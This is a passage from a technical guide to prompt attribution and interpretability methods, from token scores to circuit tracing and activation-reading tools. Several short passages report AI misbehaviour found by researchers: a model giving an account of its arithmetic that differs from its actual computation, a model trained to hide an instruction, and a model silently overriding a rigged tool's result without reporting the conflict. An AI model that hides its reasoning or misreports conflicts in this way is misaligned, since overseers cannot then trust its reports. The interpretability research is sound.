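In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out scores with a number of model calls that depends on the acceptable error, not on the length of the prompt. Their method weakens all the parts slightly and at random, then uses derivatives to infer what removing each one would do. They prove that no method with the same kind of access can need substantially fewer calls. But the developer must be able to compute gradients, which rules out most commercial services, and the guarantee assumes that the effects of complex interactions shrink quickly. Their experiment used 12 passages and a one-billion-parameter model, and they say that removing each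 passage in turn may be faster at that size. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, it would still give about 0.02 and 0.03 for the refund rules.

Sengupta and colleagues want redundant parts to score low, so their RISE score measures only the information that a part adds beyond all the others. Two exact copies of an instruction both get zero. They argue that stating a safety instruction five times shouldn't make it look five times as important. That is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know how many independent sources support an answer, but a poor fit for a developer who has to find the instruction and rewrite it. The evidence for RISE is also weak. In a test on 30 examples with GPT-2, a model from 2019, RISE and simply removing one part at a time got identical results on both measures.

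In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) present a method for services that return only text. They train a separate network on a model's past prompts and responses to learn which prompt sentences go with which response sentences. The network can then score a new pair without calling the model. They describe this as observational attribution, not causal modeling. A developer could use the scores to decide which sentences to delete first, but would still have to delete them and rerun the prompt to see whether the output changes.

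### Objections to removal tests

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences after it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Similarly, if the hand-off rule in the shop's prompt were followed by "This includes damaged parcels", deleting the rule would make "This" refer to whatever came before it. Deletion can also leave a prompt that makes little sense. In an example from Sengupta and colleagues, the removal method gave 92% of the total attribution to the user's question and almost none to the documents, because the model could hardly produce the answer without the question.

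A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the question fixed and making cuts that leave the prompt reading naturally. The objection is also weaker in debugging than in research. If the developer is thinking of deleting the payments rule, customers would get the prompt without it, so the developer needs to know that prompt's refusal rate, however odd the prompt looks.

Replacing a part avoids some gaps, but the score then depends on the replacement. PIZZA, a free tool from the company Leap, can delete a token, swap it for a fixed token or swap it for a similar one, and the three options can give different results. Butler and colleagues replace each missing part with a mask token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses no single replacement, but averages over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by how likely the model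 considers it in that position. The score is the leave-one-out log ratio with this average as the denominator. This choice is principled, but it requires full access to the model's probabilities and a lot of computation, and the paper tests it on only seven short prompts and eight small models.

For debugging, the best replacement is usually the edit the developer is considering. The developer could change "Do not discuss payments" to "Do not ask for or repeat card numbers" and measure the refusal rate. As in a replay, the edit must not tell the model what to answer, so "Always grant refunds" would not test the payments rule.

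The results also depend on the size of the parts. Leap used its tool on a prompt in which Mary puts an apple in a box labeled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to say in one word what he thinks is in the box. GPT-3.5 got it wrong. The highest score for a single word was 0.36 for "apple", followed by 0.31 for "word". Adding up the scores within each phrase gives 0.98 for "Answer in 1 word" and 0.51 for "an apple". Only these sums support Leap's conclusion that the request for a one-word answer mattered more than the contents of the box. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that ContextCite's predictions were less accurate for words than for sentences, perhaps because words depend more strongly on one another.

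Leap's tool can start with large chunks and subdivide only those whose removal has a clear effect. On a long prompt with few important words, this saves many calls. But the search can fail when causes are redundant. If the payments rule and the hand-off rule are in different chunks, removing either chunk changes little, so the search may discard both. Starting with a chunk that contains all the instructions would reveal the drop to 0.10, but the developer would still need to test combinations inside it.

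Finally, even a correct score shows only where to try an edit, and the developer still has to work out what to change. The shop added the payments rule to fix a problem with card numbers, and deleting the rule might bring that problem back. In Leap's example, the company changed the one-word request because of the score, and the model's answer improved. Shilpika and colleagues asked a small Llama model when the Cassini space probe was launched, in a prompt that labeled the background text "Passage". The reply contained the right year but was garbled. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's probabilities favored "Sentence" in its place. With that change, the reply began "The answer is 1997." These are single examples, and in each case only the new completion confirmed the repair. For the refund prompt, the developer would rewrite both rules, count refusals again, and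 rerun the conversation in which a customer pastes a card number.

### Cited sources and causal sources

Many applications ask the model to cite documents for its answer, and a developer may assume that those documents caused the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish whether a source supports a statement (corroborative) from whether it caused the model to make the statement (contributive). If a model misreads a policy and refuses a valid refund, the policy contributed to the refusal without supporting it. A model may also answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement.

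Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves to the wrong document. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, a question and five passages, and had it cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words from the answer into a passage the model had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model first correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

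The citation moved to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three datasets drawn from Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a fourth drawn from other web pages. Three models trained to search for information and rewarded for correct answers had similar rates. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why such experiments need a comparison with the unaltered text. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, 100% of answers cited the passage at least once, because they had chosen only passages that the model already cited. With the planted words, 79% to 90% did, which would look like a very strong effect without the comparison.

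The experiment shows that matching words can attract a citation, but not which passage, if any, produced the answer. The model may have known who played the Joker from its training. If the shop's assistant refuses a refund and cites section 4 of the returns policy, the developer can remove section 4 and count how often the assistant still refuses. A large drop would show that the section contributed. If the refusals continue, the section may have played no part, or one of the two rules may be enough to cause the refusal without it.

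## Scoring prompt tokens with gradients and attention

Removal experiments need a model call for every version of the prompt. A developer who can run an open-weight model can use less compute by scoring every token in the prompt at once with gradients, which engineers also use to train models.

### From a gradient to a token score

The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To explain a completion, the developer chooses a quantity F, such as the log-probability of the refusal. Software then computes the gradient of F, which gives the rate at which F changes with each number in each embedding. This takes one pass forward through the model and one pass back, however long the prompt is.

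The result is still a long list of numbers for each token. Two common formulas reduce it to one score:

gradient norm = √( g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d² )

gradient × input = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + e_d g_d

Here e₁ to e_d are the numbers in the token's embedding and g₁ to g_d are their gradients. For an embedding with only two numbers, 2 and −1, and gradients of 0.3 and 0.1, the norm is about 0.32 and gradient × input is 0.5. The norm, which is never negative, measures only how sensitive F is to the token. Gradient × input has a sign, so it can separate tokens that favor the refusal from those that oppose it, and it estimates how far F would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero.

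That estimate can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes only very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though reducing the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. For a similar reason, the two redundant refund rules both get low gradient scores, as they did with leave-one-out.

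### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's solution is to start from a neutral baseline, move in a straight line to the real input, and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

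Suppose the equation for the refund prompt, P(refusal) = 0.10 + 0.77B + 0.78C − 0.75BC, also held for rules that were only partly present. In the full prompt, the gradients are 0.02 for the payments rule and 0.03 for the hand-off rule, the same as the effects of deleting them. As both rules go from absent to fully present together, the gradient for the payments rule falls steadily from 0.77 to 0.02, averaging 0.395. The average for the hand-off rule is 0.405. These averages are the integrated gradients. They equal the Shapley values from before and have the same weakness. In the prompt that needs both rules to produce a refusal, the integrated gradients are almost unchanged, at 0.405 and 0.395, while the plain gradients rise to 0.78 and 0.77. The developer can see only from the plain gradients that rewriting one rule would be enough in that prompt.

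Integrated gradients don't always equal Shapley values. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

The scores also depend heavily on the baseline, as Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Their method combines second derivatives, which capture how the gradient changes, with attention and the effect of masking each token. They report that it beat nine other methods at giving high scores to the passage that contained the answer. However, its results reach 5.10 on a measure that, by their definition, cannot exceed 1 for a method without negative token scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

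### Why attention weights are weak evidence

A language model also computes attention weights as it runs, and these look like token scores. In each layer, the model updates its representation of a position by mixing in information from earlier positions, and the attention weights set the proportions. If "payments" has a weight of 0.6 when the model begins its refusal, a developer may conclude that the word caused the refusal.

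A position can have a large attention weight even when the information it contributes has little effect on the next token. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a rule that favors refusing from a policy that favors paying. Information also passes through many layers and reaches the output by routes other than attention.

*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores and found only weak correlations. It also found very different attention weights that left the model's output nearly the same, which suggested that the original weights were only one of many possible explanations. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objected that these substitute weights had been chosen separately for each input. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the reply also found that such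 weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. The reply weakened the case against attention as an explanation, but it did not establish that a highly weighted token caused the output.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) adds evidence against attention, which it found uninformative about whether a part of the prompt made an output more or less likely. The paper mainly studies whether open models can explain closed ones, which matters because customers of closed models can't compute gradients. When it compared the effects of deleting parts of a prompt in open and closed models, the median agreement score was 0.404 for sentences but only 0.130 for single words. An open model may therefore help a developer choose which sentences to test in a closed one, but its heatmap of single words is a poor guide.

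### Debugging a prompt with Sequence Salience

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Google researchers built for debugging prompts with gradient scores. The developer enters a prompt, gets a completion and selects part of it, such as one sentence. The tool computes a gradient norm or gradient × input for every earlier token and shades higher-scoring text darker. It works with open-weight models, including Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

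Scores for hundreds of tokens are hard to read, so the tool adds them up by word, sentence, line or paragraph. A long paragraph can then get a high total from many unimportant tokens, and with gradient × input, positive and negative scores can cancel out. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look too important, but say this caused no major problem in the cases they tried.

One of their case studies is an application that recommends restaurant dishes. Its prompt contains three worked examples, each with a customer's tastes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. The developer tests it on a customer who likes cheese, can't eat eggs and is considering quiche Lorraine. The model, a small version of Gemma, correctly writes that the dish contains eggs, but recommends trying it anyway.

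The developer selects the recommendation and views the scores by sentence. The Learning Interpretability Tool, the software that contains the tool, covers this case in a tutorial, *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*. In the tutorial's version, the instruction at the top of the prompt scores highest, followed by the analysis lines of the examples. The highest-scoring analysis line, from an example about onion soup, correctly notes that the customer dislikes onions, but the next line reads "You have to try it." The developer corrects that line, runs the model again and gets a suitable recommendation.

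The high score was on a correct line next to the mistake, and the developer found the mistake by reading that part of the heatmap. After the repair, the heatmap looked largely the same, although the answer had changed. The opposite happened in another case from the tutorial. Gemma calculated a snack booth's earnings as $995 instead of $895, and the scores were spread over many numbers. When the developer removed some calculator annotations from the prompt, the scores became concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong. Tenney and colleagues say that most such methods do not causally predict a model's behavior, and they offer the scores as a guide to what may be important.

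### What pushed the model to the wrong token

A contrastive score applies the earlier comparison between refusing and granting a refund to a single pair of tokens. The quantity to explain is a difference in logits, which are the scores a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

F = logit(wrong token) − logit(right token)

A prompt token gets a positive score if it favored the wrong choice and a negative score if it favored the right one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this scoring to failures on four public benchmarks. It used AttnLRP, which passes the difference backward through the model and divides it among the inputs at each layer. In practice, AttnLRP is a modified form of gradient × input.

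The researchers first had to find a wrong token and a right alternative for each failure. Four language models proposed the earliest wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers kept a case only if substituting the right token put the model back on a correct path and the logit difference was above 1, meaning the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the right one.

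| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Share kept | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

In most rejected cases, no single token would have corrected the answer. This limits the method more than the quality of the scores does, because many bad answers go wrong gradually or in several places.

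Among the cases Tan and colleagues kept, token scores revealed a reason for most failures on every benchmark except MATH. An appendix analyzes 57 cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, fewer than the percentages in the table imply. The scores gave a clue in 34 of them, or about 60%. If that rate held for all the cases that passed the filter, the scores would explain about one in eight of the failures collected. They then traced how scores moved between layers, which explained some of the rest, but many MATH errors remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote the wrong digit after calculating a power, and no prompt token explained the error.

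"Explained" here means that annotators looked at the scores and saw a reason. Two annotators agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their definitions. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of the EvalPlus cases.

Most often, a relevant token had too little influence. One prompt asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan and forbade commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative score, and it did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in the small model. In a coding task, an irrelevant token had too much influence. The function had to handle two numbers in either order, so its loop should have started from the smaller one. The model started from the first number and, according to the scores, did so because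 of "(a" in the prompt.

Larger models corrected most of the small model's IFEval errors, and their scores for the instructions became more negative. Tan and colleagues see this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the shift is arithmetic, because the scores divide up the logit difference. When the correct token gains on the wrong one, the total tends to become more negative whatever the reason.

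In a more direct test, they took 60 failures and masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. With AttnLRP, this took an average of 1.7 tokens and always worked. A similar method took 2.0 tokens. Plain gradients took 3.7 and failed in 3.3% of cases. In the comma example, plain gradients had put the most weight on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it doesn't show how often masking two randomly chosen tokens would have had the same effect.

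Tan and colleagues suggest using the scores to choose which words of a prompt to refine, but flipping a token doesn't mean the prompt is fixed. Their test counted a flip whenever the wrong token was no longer the most likely one, even if the right token didn't replace it. At the shop, masking "payments" in "Do not discuss payments" might stop the reply from beginning with "Unfortunately", but the model might then write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with refunds." As with removal scores, the developer still has to write a new rule and count refusals again.

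### Influence that passes through earlier output

Many methods score the prompt tokens for each output token and add up the scores. They can miss influence that passes through earlier output. Suppose the order record in the refund prompt has the wrong delivery date, and the assistant writes, "Your kettle arrived forty days ago. That is outside our thirty-day window, so I can't offer a refund." The error in the first sentence comes from the record, but the second sentence may depend more on the first than on the record.

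*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes a method called CAGE. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much the prompt and all earlier output influenced each output sentence. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each output sentence add up to 1. Then it multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the sentence of interest and adds up the products.

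For example, suppose the refusal sentence gets 0.7 of its influence from the first sentence, 0.2 from the returns policy and 0.1 from the order record. The first sentence gets 0.9 from the record and 0.1 from the policy. The totals are then:

order record = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73

returns policy = 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

The direct scores alone would rank the policy above the record. With more sentences, the matrix Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ gives the total scores over all paths, where A contains the direct scores and I is the identity matrix.

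Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models. In one test, they inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of mathematics problems and measured coverage, the share of the original sentences that received roughly equal credit for the answer. CAGE improved 17 of 20 results, by an average of 40%, but with simple sentence removal on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage rose from 0.26 to only 0.44 out of 1. Other tests removed high-scoring sentences and measured how much the output's probability fell. In these, CAGE improved every result for the two eight-billion-parameter models on two other datasets, by an average of 11%.

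The improvement relies on strong simplifications. Replacing negative scores with zero hides anything that opposed the refusal, such as a policy that favors the customer. Each output sentence's scores must add up to 1, so the text gets full credit even for a sentence that came mostly from the model's training. CAGE also needs the earlier output, so it can't trace influence through hidden reasoning.

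CAGE scores an existing completion and holds its wording fixed. If the developer corrects the delivery date and runs the model again, the first sentence will probably change too. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a score's meaning depends on what the method holds fixed, which can include the model's own output, and that a fair test must measure the same quantity as the score. To see how an edit would change the whole reply, the developer therefore needs to have the model regenerate all of it.

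### Testing whether the scores are right

No one knows the true scores, so researchers test what the scores predict. A deletion test, like the one for ContextCite, removes the highest-scoring parts and measures how far the completion's probability falls. A retention test keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and checks how much of the original output remains. Deletion roughly tests whether the tokens were necessary, and retention whether they were sufficient.

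Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on such tests in 2017 because removing parts of an input produces something unlike the model's training data. They could not tell whether a bad result came from the damaged input, the model or the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical conditions such as completeness. But a method can satisfy those conditions and still not answer the developer's question, as the two refund prompts showed.

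Later researchers kept using these tests but studied how far to trust them. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting tokens with replacing them with other text and found that the choice changed measured faithfulness by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English test settings that used deletion, the scores did worse than random ones. The paper recommends using at least two ways of removing tokens and treating disagreement between them as real uncertainty about the explanation.

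A test's result also depends on how much text it keeps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a popular retention test in which each word's score is also its chance of staying in the input. A method that gives higher scores on average therefore keeps more words, which makes it easier to preserve the output. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients kept about 18. The random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.089.

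Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method kept the same share of words on average. Random scores then had the lowest average on the retention test for both models. No method was clearly best on that test, but their own method had the best average on the removal test. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. The few darkest words in a heatmap may therefore be a poor summary of what the model's output depended on.

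A score that correctly describes the model can still mislead a developer about the task. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical relation to the correct answer. A model may use such a variable to cancel noise in another one, so the variable can influence the output without being evidence for the answer on its own.

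### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit that better testing can't remove. Its main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

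The theorem concerns questions about changes near the current input, such as whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. It assumes that the feature can vary within some range around its current value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that range. It also assumes that the family of possible models includes any behavior within the range combined with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere, which is true of moderately large neural networks. Under these assumptions, anyone who relies only on the score can't be sure of doing better than a random guess.

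For example, when a model has only one input, completeness forces that input's score to equal F(x) − F(x′). If the output is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 at the current input, the score is 0.8. One model's output may still be rising at the current input while another's has passed its peak and is falling. The score is 0.8 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which way to change the input. The proof constructs such pairs of models for any number of inputs.

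This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained model could be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. None of the networks were language models, so the results are weak evidence of how often a heatmap of a prompt would mislead.

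The theorems still allow some uses of these scores. Plain gradients correctly identify sensitivity to small enough changes. Scores can also be reliable when the model is known to be simple, for example linear. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. But rewriting a rule is rarely a tiny change, and a language model isn't linear. For such cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times, as the shop's developer does when counting refusals.

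## Tracing a completion through the model's internal features

Token scores link words in the prompt to the completion but leave out the model's intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for recovering some of those steps, one output token at a time. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

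### Building an attribution graph

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. The numbers the model computes inside its layers are called activations. Labeling individual neurons explains little, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

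Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the neuron blocks with a much larger set of units called features. The training rewards a close match to the blocks' output and penalizes activating many features at once. Many of the features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

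The transcoder is cross-layer, meaning that each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron blocks at that layer and all later ones. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a concept that persists through the model appears as a long chain of nearly identical features. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

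Putting the transcoder in place of all the neuron blocks gives a replacement model, which only approximates the original. For each prompt they study, the researchers correct it. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real block's, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and freeze them. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. With attention (and some scaling factors) frozen, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

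effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of the effects it receives. If a Texas feature receives 3.0 from Dallas features, 0.5 from features for the word "state" and 0.7 from error terms, its total input is 4.2, and about 71% of that comes from the Dallas features.

An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the graph. It adds up each node's influence on the output over all paths, much as CAGE does for sentences, and keeps the most influential nodes. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of the behavior that the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

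The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. But the model could have memorized a similar sentence and answered without identifying Texas.

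In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that favors naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that favor the token "Austin". The graph also contains a path that bypasses the Texas features.

The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that makes naming a capital more likely. The model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group instead, the model's completions were no longer capitals.

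Swapping features provided stronger evidence. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". The intermediate step therefore influences the answer, but the swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes when the features are left unchanged. Some swaps required a stronger intervention, particularly when the new features represented a place that wasn't a US state.

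A similar graph could show the intermediate steps behind the refund refusal, which removal experiments can't. Suppose the developer traces the word "Unfortunately" and finds that the payments rule and the words "money back" both feed features for forbidden topics, which then feed refusal features. The model would seem to be treating a refund as a payment, so the developer could add to the prompt that the rule doesn't cover refunds.

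A model can also refuse because certain features did not activate. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it responded with an apology. In the graph, features that respond to any conversation between a person and an assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features. The model declines by default, and features for familiar names normally suppress that response. But a graph shows only active features, so the researchers could see the suppression only by comparing this prompt with one about Michael Jordan.

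### A wrong account of a right answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph contains two main routes that combine to give this answer. One approximates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other handles only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

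The researchers also asked the model for the sum in a chat, then asked how it got the answer. Its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in school. A graph for the "95" in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the first graph. The method the model described is valid, but it didn't match the traced computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process. This is one sum in one model, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen but not how often.

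### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model computed.

Part of the problem is that the replacement model is a rough copy. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder was less accurate, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the research model.

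The corrections, called error terms, make the output match by construction, but they have no inputs and no meaning that a person can read. In one failed case, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled capitals and spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features came from.

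Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why the model moved information from one position to another, only what it moved. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on option B but didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes many graphs "essentially useless". The limitation could matter a great deal for prompts, because a model's choice between two instructions may depend on attention in the same way.

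The interventions can't fill this gap, because they also hold attention fixed. They are coarse too, since the researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the layer where the effect is largest. More systematic checks gave mixed results. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged further on, so short chains in a graph deserve more trust than long ones. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for image generators, reports median correlations of 0.64 and 0.57 for two models between the graphs and the effects of removing single nodes.

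### What a developer can run

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for open-weight models, and a website where anyone can generate them. Users can also change feature values and see how the output changes. The first examples used Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, which are far smaller than the models behind most commercial assistants. Other groups have extended the approach. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for cross-layer transcoders and their graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to models that also process images, but human experts still have to derive the final circuit.

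If nobody has published a transcoder for the developer's model, training one takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B. The smaller transcoder has about 63 billion parameters, judging by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token. At 16-bit precision it would take up roughly 130 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 5 gigabytes for Gemma 2 2B itself. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, would need about 18 gigabytes.

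A trained person then has to read the graph. According to Lindsey and colleagues, such a reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the interventions. If only one prompt in four gives useful insight and the unsuccessful graphs take as long to read, each useful graph takes four to eight hours. A developer could test dozens of edits to the refund prompt in that time.

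Customers of a closed model can't trace it, because the provider doesn't give them its activations. They can trace an open model on the same prompt, but the two models may work differently inside, and even the effects of deleting sentences from the prompt agree only moderately between open and closed models. The open model's graph can still suggest an edit to test on the deployed assistant, such as clarifying the payments rule.

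### Turning activations into text

Some researchers instead train a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study and train it to answer questions about the original's activations. The user runs the original on a prompt, records its activations at some of the tokens, and writes a question for the oracle with a placeholder for each recorded activation. Software then adds each one to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder:

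h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the recorded activation, h is the oracle's own activation, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it.

The training set has about a million examples. They include questions about instructions in the original model's prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded tokens. Training for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours of H100 time, far less than the estimate for a transcoder on a model of similar size.

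There is no general ground truth for what activations represent, so Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models with known secrets. In one test, a model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt and had learned not to reveal it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In a harder test, researchers had taught models facts about invented people, and the prompt contained only a name. The oracles for open-weight models reported the right fact about 14% of the time, although the models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

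Natural language autoencoders need neither a question nor an answer key. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recreate the activation. They score the round trip as follows:

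variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

An autoencoder scores 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one of their cases, this helped explain a fault that an execution trace would have shown but not explained. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. The researchers then built an attribution graph, in which features for a number ending in 91 outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. Because the two methods are so different, their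 agreement is much better evidence than the descriptions alone.

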